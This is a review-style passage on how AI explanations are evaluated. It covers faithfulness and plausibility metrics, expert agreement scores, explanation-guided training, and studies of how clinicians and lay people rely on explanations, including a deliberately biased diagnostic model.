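Each attribution scores best on one test. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is 0. But A and B alone score only 1, which gives them the worst sufficiency. Removing C and D leaves only A and B, so the score falls from 20 to 1, which gives the third attribution the best comprehensiveness. These figures are exact, so more careful measurement would not settle which attribution is the most faithful.

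According to the paper, calling an explanation "faithful" is incomplete until someone decides what the explanation is supposed to tell its reader. For example, a highlighted phrase could mean that the model needed those words to reach its decision, or that those words alone were enough. The tester has to decide what the reader will take the explanation to mean, which changes to the input are relevant to that meaning, and how to combine the results. The paper looks to the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose to justify these choices.

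A developer who wants to know whether a pneumonia model depends on the marker should use a test like comprehensiveness and replace the marker with ordinary background, since a black square could itself change the output. If the clinic wants to show its nurses only the highlighted words of each message, sufficiency matters more, because the nurses need to know whether the model would give the same output from those words alone. A refused applicant who can correct one error in her record needs to know how changing one factor at a time affects the decision, which is closer to what infidelity measures in the example above.

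How a test combines its results can matter just as much. Most of these tests report an average, which is reasonable for comparing two explanation methods, but a hospital that worries about rare, serious mistakes should also look at the worst cases. In the prediction test, the average gain was respectable even though some explanations misled every predictor.

Before making these choices, the tester should rule out ordinary measurement error. If two tests approximate the same quantity in different ways and disagree, at least one is inaccurate, and more samples or a check on a model with known reasons may show which. If the tests measure different quantities, the tester should choose one before seeing the scores. When a supplier runs eight tests and then finds a justification for the one its product passed, that justification doesn't show that the test was appropriate. When the setting doesn't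 determine which test to use, as with linked factors in credit refusals, the tester should report both results and say what each one measures.

The paper covers only attributions and rationales, but the same approach helps with self-explanations. When Claude explains how it adds 36 and 59, its account passes any test of whether the method gives the right total, which is what a pupil wants. But a researcher who wants to know how the model computes the total needs to test the account against the model's internal activity, and it fails that test.

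## Measuring and raising agreement with experts

Agreement with experts is in one respect easier to test than faithfulness, because researchers can ask experts what they expect. For a text or an image, they usually ask people to mark the words or outline the region they would give as the reason. They can also interview people, as Naveed and colleagues did before designing their explanations of fake reviews, or ask experts to write down general criteria for a good reason. Marks are the easiest to turn into a score, but they apply only to the text or image that was marked. Criteria also cover cases that no expert has seen, though they are harder to apply.

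### Counting shared words

The usual scores compare the words in the explanation with the words the expert marked. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of shared words by the number of words in either set. F1 divides the number of shared words by the average size of the two sets.

IoU = words both marked ÷ words either marked

F1 = 2 × words both marked ÷ (words in the explanation + words the expert marked)

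IoU and F1 both run from 0 to 1. In the clinic's message about chest pain, the model's rationale was "crushing pain in my chest". Suppose a triage nurse marks "since lunch", "crushing", "chest" and "cancelled", because the sudden onset and the change of plans also worry her. The two selections have five words each and share two, so IoU is 2/8 = 0.25 and F1 is 4/10 = 0.40.

These scores are low for a rationale that did well on both deletion tests, and for two readings of the message that hardly differ. Three of the six unshared words are "pain", "in" and "my", which the nurse left out because "crushing" and "chest" seemed enough. A supplier can also make the same result look better by quoting F1 instead of IoU, because F1 equals 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU) for any single comparison.

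A few examples that match readers' expectations are no safer as evidence. Zhou and colleagues examined a sentiment model that gave the word "memorable" a credit of 0.48 in one film review, much as a reader would expect. Across the dataset, the model gave at least that much credit to even more positive words, such as "flawless", only 3.1% of the time. To get a rule that held about 90% of the time, they had to widen the range to anything between −0.01 and 1, which is so wide that a reader learns almost nothing from it.

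### How much experts disagree

A score against one expert means little until researchers know how well a second expert would have scored. They often measure agreement between experts with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.84 for words that show sentiment, 0.64 for words that make a sentence grammatical or not, and 0.46 for words that mark a post as hate speech. Few people would dispute that "excellent" shows sentiment, but whether a word marks a post as hate speech depends on context. The two higher figures are probably inflated, because the annotators checked words that a language model had already picked out.

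Expertise may improve agreement, but the evidence is thin. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports agreement (alpha) of 0.49 among three annotators of English hate-speech data and 0.62 between two experts who marked Portuguese comments. But the experts had an easier task, with two categories to choose from instead of three. In *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), two experts in European human rights law marked the reasons in 76 pairings of a case with an article of the Convention. They agreed so little, even on their own subject, that the researchers turned to studying the sources of disagreement.

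The instructions given to annotators also affect which words they highlight. In *LiTEx* (2025), two annotators read a written explanation and highlighted the words that supported it. Their highlights had an IoU of 0.89 with each other, but only 0.66 and 0.71 with the original dataset's highlights.

People can also agree on an answer without agreeing on the reasons. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) gives an example in which every annotator judged that one sentence about wrecks and excited fans followed from another, yet alpha for their highlights was 0.08. In another example, alpha for the highlights was higher, at 0.43, but the annotators split almost evenly over whether "simile" followed from "metaphor", contradicted it or neither. They highlighted similar words but reasoned differently about them, and an overlap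 score doesn't measure that difference.

Agreement between people therefore sets a rough ceiling on a model's score. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024), annotators marking evidence for and against factual claims had an average macro F1 of 0.57 with one another. (Macro F1 averages the scores for marked and unmarked words, so it isn't comparable with the nurse's 0.40.) A model that scored 0.55 on that task would agree with an annotator about as well as another annotator does. Pooling the annotators' marks would hide which annotators the model agrees with. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) instead scores models against each group of annotators separately and reports the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups.

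### Scoring explanations against written criteria

Experts' limited time is the main obstacle to measuring and raising agreement with them. In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) cite a project in which seven physicians assessed just 18 explanations of sepsis diagnoses. The *T-FIX* team wanted to consult experts once and then score any number of new explanations automatically.

Havaldar and colleagues recruited five medical experts, three cosmologists and two psychologists. For each task, OpenAI's o3 model searched the literature and drafted a list of criteria, which the experts then corrected and extended. One criterion for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is that patients over 65 are more likely to deteriorate quickly and die. The experts left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged. The drafts may have been good, but people also tend to accept a reasonable list they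 are given, and Havaldar and colleagues describe no comparison with experts who wrote criteria without a draft.

A second language model scores each explanation. It splits the explanation into single claims, merges repetitions, and gives 0 to any claim that the input doesn't support or that doesn't help explain the prediction. It groups the remaining claims under the criteria they relate to. A claim gets 1 if its group fully captures a criterion, 0.5 if it partly does, and 0 otherwise. A claim in several groups keeps its best score. The explanation's score is the average over all its claims. For example, suppose an explanation of a sepsis warning makes five claims. If two match fully, one matches partly, one is irrelevant and one is invented, the explanation scores (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.5.

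The score is an average over the claims in an explanation, so it doesn't penalise omissions. An explanation that makes only one claim scores 1 if that claim is sound. The score also doesn't measure faithfulness, because the scoring model compares the claims with the patient's record, not with the workings of the model that made the prediction.

Havaldar and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Gemini 2.5 models on 700 examples from seven tasks. The cosmology tasks used maps of matter in the universe and the changing brightness of objects such as supernovae. In psychology, the models judged politeness and emotion in text. In medicine, they identified safe areas in images of gallbladder surgery and predicted cardiac arrest and sepsis. Scores in cosmology and psychology were mostly between 0.63 and 0.91. In medicine they ranged from 0.22 to 0.77, and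 the best score for sepsis was 0.56. Asking the models to reason step by step or to question themselves didn't reliably help.

Accuracy and expert alignment were not consistently linked. With the simplest prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 identified only 8% of the astronomical objects correctly, but its explanations scored 0.78 for expert alignment. On cardiac arrest, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 68% of the time and scored 0.53, while Claude Opus 4.5 was right 45% of the time and scored 0.68. A doctor who chose between these two models by how expert their explanations sounded would have chosen the less accurate one.

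The study may have missed a weak link between good reasons and good answers. With 100 examples per task, it had an 86% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 but only a 52% chance of detecting one of 0.2. Some tasks were also so hard that many correct answers may have been lucky guesses, which would weaken any such link.

The scores depend on which model does the scoring. Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations of the matter maps scored 0.74 with GPT-5-mini as the judge and 0.45 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, although the strongest and weakest models mostly stayed the same. Experts who reviewed the scores largely agreed with them but found some too generous. One explanation classified an object as a Type Ia supernova because it had faded at every wavelength. The judge gave this full marks, but the experts gave it half because many other short-lived objects fade in the same way. A hospital could use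 such scores to compare models, but setting a pass mark would be unwise.

### Three ways to raise agreement

Suppose the hospital's radiologists find that the marker model's maps hardly ever match their outlines. The hospital could retrain the model or change only its explanations, the two options that Jin and colleagues distinguished. It could also keep the faithful content and put it in terms that radiologists use.

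If retraining works, the maps change because the model's reasons have changed. The hospital hasn't changed the explanation method, so the maps may still reveal the marker if retraining fails.

Translating a faithful explanation into radiologists' terms also keeps it connected to the model. The hospital might replace a list of influential pixels with the statement that the model relied on a marker outside the lungs. This follows Sullivan's rule as long as the translation omits nothing that affected the output, but it can raise agreement only as far as the model's real reasons allow. For the marker model, it would make the explanation clearer but leave the overlap with the outlines at zero. A translation can still go wrong if its vocabulary is too narrow, since a system that can name only findings in the lung cannot mention a marker.

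If the hospital changed only the explanation, it would reward the explanation for resembling what radiologists say, regardless of what the model did. It could shift every map towards the region radiologists usually outline, or train a separate program to write reports like theirs. Jacovi and Goldberg give a text generator trained on human explanations as an example of a method that is plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. Like the auditor's method that always matches expert opinion, such a generator could write the same paragraph whichever model was in use.

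### Training a model to use the experts' reasons

Explanation-guided learning trains a model on human-marked reasons as well as correct answers. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether it changes what a model relies on or only how its explanations look. They trained image models to name garments pasted onto photographs, and added one of three shortcuts to the images: a coloured square in the upper-left corner, a particular type of background, or a tint over the whole image. Each shortcut matched the correct answer in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. The garment's outline served as the human-marked reason.

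They compared four training methods, each of which adds a term to the usual penalty for wrong answers.

| Method | What the extra training rewards | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The right answer when only the garment is visible | Largest and most reliable gains against shortcuts |
| Uncertainty | An undecided answer when the garment is hidden | Rarely helped |
| Invariance | Little attribution outside the garment | More plausible maps, small gains in accuracy |
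| Alignment | An attribution map that matches the garment's outline | More plausible maps, small gains in accuracy |

The first two methods change the images the model learns from, while Invariance and Alignment act on its attribution maps. A fifth version combined all four.

To test whether models relied on shortcuts, the researchers measured accuracy on images where the shortcut appeared at random, and on images showing only the garment or only the shortcut. Without guidance, the models trained with a coloured square did better on the square alone than on the garment alone. Sufficiency training raised accuracy on the random-shortcut images by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with at most 1.6 points for Invariance and Alignment. It worked best for squares and backgrounds, which, unlike the tint, can be cut away from the garment. The gains may be slightly overstated, because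 the researchers chose each method's strength by its accuracy on those same random-shortcut images.

They measured plausibility mainly by importance mass, the share of a map's total credit that falls inside the outline. Importance mass can be high when IoU is low. For example, a map with 90% of its credit on a spot covering a twentieth of the outlined area has an importance mass of 0.9. Invariance and Alignment raised importance mass by up to 14 points on average. The improvement was clearest in maps made by methods closely related to the one used in training, and weaker in maps from LIME and other methods that alter the image. Training therefore improved a particular kind of map more than it increased the models' reliance on the garment.

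Neither kind of improvement guaranteed faithful explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues tested fidelity by altering pixels in the order each map ranked them. For backgrounds that matched the answer 95% of the time, Sufficiency made the model more accurate and more reliant on the garment, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods. For the coloured square, the combined version improved accuracy, reliance on the garment and plausibility, but fidelity again fell. The researchers suggest that the maps had shifted towards the garment more than the model had. Training on blanked-out backgrounds might also make a model less sensitive to blanked-out pixels, which would lower the fidelity score, but they got similar results when they added noise instead.

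They compare the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it directly. They used artificial images, and shortcuts in real images may be harder to separate from the evidence. Still, a hospital retraining its pneumonia model would do better to crop out the marker than to penalise maps that highlight it. It should then check the model on images without the marker, because the maps could look better even if the model hasn't changed.

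### Do the two standards conflict?

Some researchers have measured both standards and reached opposite conclusions. Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, compared six attribution methods on two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. The models classified the sentiment of film reviews, the intent behind spoken-style requests and the topics of newsgroup posts. Lu and Ma measured faithfulness with deletion tests, and plausibility by comparing each method's ranking of the words with GPT-4's. They used GPT-4 in place of a human expert after its rankings on a sample correlated well (0.71 to 0.86) with those of one language-processing researcher.

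Shapley values and LIME did best on both standards, and Lu and Ma concluded that the two standards can be complementary. On the topic task with BERT, Shapley values scored 0.89 for comprehensiveness and LIME scored 0.69. GPT-4's choice of words scored 0.58, higher than any method based on gradients or attention, although GPT-4 had no access to BERT's workings. BERT presumably relied on many of the words that a good reader would pick.

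The evidence of agreement is weaker than it looks. The full word rankings correlated only weakly with GPT-4's. Lu and Ma put more weight on the four most important words, where Shapley values and LIME matched over 60% of GPT-4's choices on sentiment and intent. But those texts averaged only seven to nine words, so four words picked at random would match about 45% to 54%.

In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) instead report a trade-off between resembling human explanations and matching the classifier's answers. Their system uses a small language model to explain classifiers that combine images and text. They compared two versions of it. One was trained only to imitate reference explanations. The full version was also trained to reproduce the classifier's answers, including those it gave when the researchers overwrote parts of its internal activity. In one example,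 a classifier answers "yes" when asked whether a picture shows a storm. The imitating version explains that "the answer is in the sky above the clouds", which resembles the human explanation but doesn't give the classifier's answer. The full version writes "yes because it is black and white".

For one classifier on this kind of question, full training raised the main faithfulness score from 11 to 40 out of 100, while a plausibility score based on words shared with the human explanation fell from 0.57 to 0.33. But for a different classifier, on hateful memes, faithfulness rose from 18 to 53 and plausibility stayed at 0.70.

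However, the faithfulness score measures only whether the answer in the explanation matches the classifier's answer, both normally and after internal changes. It doesn't test the reason given. The classifier may well have relied on the lack of colour, as Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest, but confirming this would require adding colour to the picture and seeing whether the answer changed.

| | Lu and Ma | Bandyopadhyay and colleagues |
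|---|---|---|
| What they compared | Six existing attribution methods | One explainer, trained for different goals |
| Test of faithfulness | Effect of removing or keeping the top words | Match with the classifier's answers |
| Reference explanations | GPT-4's word rankings | Sentences by people, or by GPT-4o with human checks |
| Conclusion | The standards can be complementary | Gains on one standard can cost the other |

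Both results can be right. Lu and Ma's models were over 90% accurate on sentiment and intent, and a short film review contains few words that could justify the correct label. Faithful explanations therefore probably seldom conflict with human ones on these tasks, as Siegel and colleagues argue for common-sense tasks. But if a classifier detects storms by the lack of colour, a faithful explanation has to differ from the human one, whatever method produces it.

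The studies also differ in what they compare. A poor attribution method is likely to miss both the model's reasons and the expert's, so scores on the two standards rise together when researchers compare good methods with poor ones. Comparisons between language models often show the same pattern. On medical questions, *LExT* (2025) found that Llama and Gemma did well on both standards and that Phi 3.5 and Meditron did badly on both. Yeo and colleagues also found that the two scores rose together, but they had GPT-4o rate plausibility on qualities such as clarity, which a more capable model would probably improve anyway. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues changed the goals of a single explainer, which is a better way to expose a trade-off.

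Their choice of reference explanations probably made the trade-off look larger. Scoring explanations by the words they share with the references favours the version trained only to imitate such references, and it penalises accurate explanations that use different words. Two people who had not seen the references rated 150 explanations on how well each justified the classifier's prediction. The full version scored slightly higher than the imitating one, 2.49 to 2.29 out of 5, but its writing was a little less fluent.

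Tests of faithfulness can also disagree, so a fairer comparison would change only the model and keep the tests and reference explanations the same. The models should be ones whose reasons researchers already know.

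## How experts and lay people respond to explanations

An explanation can match radiologists' outlines or pass a test of faithfulness and still not help anyone diagnose a patient. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to give it to people and record what they do. Many researchers instead ask people how much they trust the system. Afroogh and colleagues define trust as psychological confidence in a system and reliance as practical dependence on it. A doctor may have one without the other, for instance if she follows the advice of a model she says she distrusts.

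### What a user test has to measure

In an invented example, a model advises radiologists on whether patients have pneumonia. Radiologists who see only the advice follow it in 80% of the cases where it is right and 40% of the cases where it is wrong. A persuasive explanation raises these figures to 90% and 70%.

| | Advice alone | Advice with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice they follow | 80% | 90% |
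| Wrong advice they follow | 40% | 70% |
| Their accuracy if the model is right 90% of the time | 78% | 84% |
| Their accuracy if the model is right 50% of the time | 70% | 60% |

The explanation looks like a success at a hospital where the model is right 90% of the time, even though radiologists now accept seven in ten of the model's mistakes instead of four in ten. If the model is right only half the time at another hospital, perhaps because the X-rays there have no marker in the corner, the same explanation makes radiologists less accurate. An experiment therefore has to include wrong advice and report separately how people respond to it. It also needs a group that gets the advice without an explanation, so that researchers can tell whether people were following the advice or the explanation.

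Some experiments with clinicians include no wrong advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* gave physicians only advice that experts had verified, with or without marks on the X-ray. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also used only correct advice, which it lists as a limitation. Both report benefits, but neither could have detected overreliance.

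### Doctors, students and butterflies

Han and colleagues compared the two standards using the invented maps and fidelity scores described earlier. They asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students to imagine that a company or regulator had hired them to recommend or reject image classifiers. In each of three tasks, participants classified four images themselves. After classifying each image, they saw a saliency map and a fidelity score near 0.05 or 0.95. The score represented the share of nearby inputs on which the explanation agreed with the model. The researchers told participants that each image involved a different model and that every model was 97% accurate. They then converted participants' answers to a trust score from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

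One task was to distinguish pneumonia from a collapsed lung on X-rays, which doctors, but not students, should be able to do. The other two used butterflies so that the researchers could decide who the experts were. They taught only the students to tell male monarchs from females, and taught both groups to tell monarchs from viceroys, a similar-looking species.

The table gives the average change in trust for the two tasks on which experts and lay people differed. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

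| Task and group | Aligned instead of unaligned map, high fidelity | Aligned instead of unaligned map, low fidelity | High instead of low fidelity, aligned map | High instead of low fidelity, unaligned map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, doctors (experts) | 1.81* | 1.11* | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| X-rays, students (lay) | 0.23 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Butterfly sexes, students (experts) | 1.5* | 1.05* | 0.5 | 0.05 |
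| Butterfly sexes, doctors (lay) | −0.1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.8* |

Experts' trust followed alignment in both tasks. Lay people's trust tended to follow fidelity, but only one of their four fidelity results was significant, in the butterfly task. When both groups knew how to tell monarchs from viceroys, both followed alignment. A short lesson made students respond to butterfly maps much as doctors responded to X-rays, which suggests that the response comes from knowledge of the subject rather than anything peculiar to doctors.

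Han and colleagues conclude that expertise creates a bias and that lay people are right to look at faithfulness, but their figures support a narrower criticism of the experts. If a map has a fidelity of 0.95 and highlights the wrong part of the lung, the model is probably relying on the wrong part of the lung, and a careful doctor should reject it. The change of 1.81 is therefore appropriate. The change of 1.11 is the mistake. At a fidelity of 0.05 the map reveals almost nothing about the model, so whether it looks sensible shouldn't have mattered to the doctors.

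The lay response isn't clearly right either. A fidelity of 0.95 means the map describes the model accurately, but the model itself may still be poor. A student who can't tell whether the map highlights the right region has learned very little about whether to recommend the model.

The experiment also has weaknesses that make its figures uncertain:

- The groups were small, and Han and colleagues made them smaller by keeping only experts who classified all four images correctly and lay people who got all four wrong. Out of 22 people guessing between two answers, one or two would get all four wrong, so either the lay participants shared a misconception or the researchers applied a looser rule than the one they describe.
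- They divided 0.05 by their 36 tests to set the threshold for significance and gave the result as 0.0001, but it is about 0.0014. Their asterisks fit the correct figure. The doctors' 1.11 has a p-value of about 0.0002, so it passes the correct threshold but not the stated one.
- The appendix lists the same two test statistics for the doctors' X-ray results and for one group in the monarch and viceroy task, although the average changes differ. One pair may be a copying error.
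- When a map looked right but had low fidelity, the doctors trusted the X-ray model more than the students did, by 0.91 points, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.15). The experiment therefore doesn't establish that doctors are more easily misled than students by this kind of explanation.

The researchers gave the students the fidelity score, so the students' use of it is not evidence that lay people could recognise an unfaithful explanation on their own.

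Alignment seems to matter much less when the explanations come from a working system. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* used the F1 formula to measure the overlap between the skin features cited by clinicians and by the AI. When clinicians and the AI agreed on the diagnosis, the correlation between overlap and trust was only 0.087, compared with −0.05 when clinicians saw no explanations. Much of the difference from Han and colleagues' results could be because they drew maps that were plainly right or plainly wrong, whereas real explanations usually fall somewhere in between.

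### Explanations built from users' own reasoning

Since lay people often can't judge whether an explanation matches expert knowledge, a designer can try to match their everyday reasoning instead. Naveed and colleagues did this for fake product reviews, with a method they call MIND-X. It has six steps:

1. Choose the classifier. They used ChatGPT 5.0 to sort reviews into real and fake.
2. Find out how users think about the task, in their case through ten interviews.
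3. Have a language model explain each decision in users' terms. The prompt asked it to name a cue, describe how a person would perceive it, and say what follows.
4. Choose the goals of the explanation. Theirs were understandability, satisfaction, trust, decision support, persuasiveness and low mental effort.
5. Have the language model adapt the explanation to its readers, here shoppers in a hurry. At this step it received only the earlier explanation and not the review itself.
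6. Test the result with users.

For the test, 166 online shoppers each looked at six reviews. Each review came with two explanations, one written and one that highlighted influential words in the text. Participants compared the two, and the researchers scored their answers from −2 (highlighting much better) to 2 (writing much better). On average, participants rated the written explanations better on every measure, with scores of 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust, 1.20 for decision support, 1.04 for persuasiveness and 0.83 for mental effort.

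Naveed and colleagues analysed the 996 ratings as if each came from a different person, which makes the averages look more precise than they are. The preference is still real, because even if each person's six ratings counted as one, the margin of error for satisfaction would grow only from about 0.06 to 0.16. But it is probably one preference rather than six. Satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of 0.99, and trust and decision support had a correlation of 0.96, so participants seem to have formed a general impression and applied it to nearly every question.

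The experiment didn't test whether that impression led to better judgements. Participants agreed that the written explanation had helped them make a better decision, but the researchers recorded no decisions. ChatGPT had also classified all the reviews correctly, so participants never had the chance to accept a wrong classification. The highlighted words came from a different classifier, so participants were comparing explanations of two systems. A few did prefer the highlights because they were quicker to take in, and several suggested combining both kinds of explanation.

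### Clinicians and a biased model

In a randomised experiment published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues studied what happens when AI advice is wrong. In 13 US states, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each participant saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians received the predictions with explanations and 231 without.

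Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of advice added or took away.

| | Predictions alone | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model's harm was much larger than the standard model's benefit. Explanations reduced the harm by about 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made things slightly worse or prevented more than half of the damage. This interpretation is possible because some clinicians saw no explanations. Without that group, readers could have attributed the 9.1-point fall to the explanations, when most or all of it came from the advice.

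The explanations gave clinicians reason to doubt the model. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, much like a map that highlights the corner marker in the pneumonia example. Such an explanation is useful only if clinicians who see it discount the model's advice, and these clinicians mostly didn't.

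This is hard to reconcile with Han and colleagues' doctors, who readily rejected models with odd-looking maps. The results may differ because the studies asked different questions. Han and colleagues asked doctors whether to recommend a model, so the map was the main thing they had to judge. Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians what was wrong with a patient, and the clinicians saw the map alongside the symptoms, laboratory results and X-ray. Han and colleagues also analysed only those experts who already knew the right answer. A clinician who is unsure of the diagnosis has more reason to follow the model, and may assume it has found something she missed. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants in Jabbour and colleagues' study didn't know that models could be systematically biased.

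A hospital therefore shouldn't rely on clinicians to notice a model's shortcut while they are treating patients, even if the explanation maps reveal it. It would do better to give the maps to someone whose job is to evaluate the model and who sees enough of them to spot a pattern.

### How the form of an explanation changes reliance

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of explaining the same kind of AI advice. In the study, 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, interpreted chest X-rays with AI assistance (Health Imaging, *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*). Local explanations pointed to a specific area of the image, while global explanations used similar images from earlier examinations. Each physician evaluated eight cases with suggestions from a simulated assistant that performed about as well as experts (Applied Radiology, *Study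 Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*).

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) summarises the finding that local explanations made radiologists more accurate and more willing to accept the AI's recommendations than global explanations did. Prinster and colleagues add that the type of explanation affected physicians' performance and trust even when they weren't aware of it, so asking them about its influence would not have revealed the effect.

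In the invented example at the start of this section, accuracy and acceptance would rise together at the hospital where the model is usually right. With a worse model, the same readiness to accept advice would do harm. Paul Yi, one of the senior researchers, gave a similar warning in a press release from RSNA, the North American radiology society whose journal published the study. He said that relying too much on the computer is a problem because AI isn't always right.

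Saliency maps sometimes add even less. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time by themselves, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The last increase was not significant, and some of it could have come from looking at the same scan again, since the surgeons went through the conditions in a fixed order.

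### Physicians and language models

*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports on a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues that compared several formats for a language model's explanations. Radiologists made the most accurate diagnoses when the explanation set out the model's reasoning step by step, and they were also better at knowing when to rely on the model. A differential diagnosis, which lists competing possibilities, is a familiar clinical format, but it made radiologists more likely to follow incorrect suggestions.

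This result is a warning against assuming that an explanation is safe because it matches experts' expectations, although it concerns the explanation's layout and not the reasons in it. One possible cause is that a list of diagnoses leaves out the steps a radiologist could check, while its familiar form makes it look complete.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, are more suspicious of step-by-step reasoning, arguing that it resembles human thought closely enough for people to credit the model with understanding and then defer to it. They would discourage asking models to give users reasons at all. They ran no experiment to test this argument, and Spitzer and colleagues' result counts against applying it to every case. Written steps may help a radiologist who can check each one against the image, even if they misdescribe how the model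 reached its answer, but they give someone who can't check them only the impression that the model has thought the matter through.

Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, studied a kind of explanation that is easier to check. They compared the older GPT-4o with two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, one with tools such as literature searches and clinical calculators and one without. Three physicians judged the answers to 315 cases without knowing which model had written them. In one case, a woman with poorly controlled asthma had a racing heartbeat. The version without tools recommended adenosine, the standard first treatment. The version with tools also considered adenosine first, but it searched the guidelines, found that the drug could dangerously narrow her airways, and recommended verapamil instead. A physician could check that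 warning in the same guideline.

The physicians preferred the tool-using version's reasoning in 84.1% of cases. Yan and colleagues found that they did so most often because it cited literature and guidelines (44.9% of the preferred cases), and next most often because it pointed to the relevant part of an image (26.0%). When physicians rejected its reasoning, the most common fault was circular reasoning (42.0%).

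Its answers were correct in only 34.9% of cases. Yan and colleagues count it as overreliance when a physician ranked a wrong answer first, which happened with 23.9% of the tool-using version's wrong answers and 27.4% of the other version's. These figures are weak evidence about reliance. The physicians had to rank the three models' answers in every case, so a wrong answer came first whenever all three were wrong. Random ranking would put each model first a third of the time. The physicians also said which answer they would be willing to adopt, without having to treat anyone. Yan and colleagues call this "behavioral trust", but it is a stated preference.

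The figures also don't show that visible tool use protects against overreliance. The gap of 3.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance, since one version gave about 205 wrong answers and the other about 245. Yan and colleagues report a significant advantage for the tool-using version, but they combined overreliance with the opposite error, failing to rank a correct answer first. That error was much rarer for the tool-using version (4.6% against 52.9%), partly because two correct answers to the same case can't both come first.

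The visible tool use is only partly faithful. The physician can see what the model searched for and what it found, but as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, she can't see the process that determines why, when and how it uses a particular tool. This may not matter much for a treatment decision, as long as she checks the guideline herself.

### What people say and what they do

Experiments that record both opinions and decisions often find that people's opinions of explanations don't match the explanations' effect on their decisions. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for 16 patients each. For some patients they had no advice, and for others they saw what other doctors had prescribed, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with a simple explanation of which features mattered. The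 AI's suggestions strongly influenced the doses, but adding an explanation did not increase that influence. How useful doctors said the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations had influenced their prescriptions.

A questionnaire alone would have shown the researchers which doctors liked the explanations, but not how those doctors prescribed. The same limitation weakens much other evidence. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found that explanations were associated with higher perceived trust in four of seven medical imaging studies, had little or no effect in two, and had unclear results in one. These findings don't show whether the clinicians who reported more trust made better decisions.

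People may also prefer a way of working that doesn't give their best results. Kraft and colleagues asked eight sleep specialists to mark arousals, brief disruptions of sleep visible in brain-wave recordings. Each worked through about twelve hours of data, sometimes alone and sometimes with AI. The AI gave predictions with or without explanations, and the specialists used it either from the start or afterwards, to review their own marks. Predictions with explanations worked best when used for review, with a median improvement of about 30% over predictions alone in identifying individual events. But most specialists preferred to have help from the start, which was also faster. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

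Reviewing afterwards may work because the specialist has already formed her own opinion and can use the explanation to decide whether a disagreement is her mistake or the model's. The 30% figure is rough, however, because there were only eight participants. The transparent version also displayed the model's confidence and its decision threshold, so the feature attributions may not account for the whole effect. Kraft and colleagues report that specialists with AI outperformed those without it, but they measured everyone against the standard used to train the AI, which favours people who agree with the AI.

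People can also express preferences about explanations that they barely read. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 lay people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion (with an explanation in most groups), and then made a final choice. In the later part of the study, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation, and 87% of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. Across the study, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 44.8% of cases.

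The hidden instruction was a severe test because it appeared in the easiest case, where every participant already agreed with the AI. Participants spent about 46% less time on their final choice when the AI agreed with them, so a person who makes the same mistake as the model is unlikely to find it by reading the explanation. Highlighting nearly doubled the time participants took compared with no explanation, and a written explanation roughly quadrupled it.

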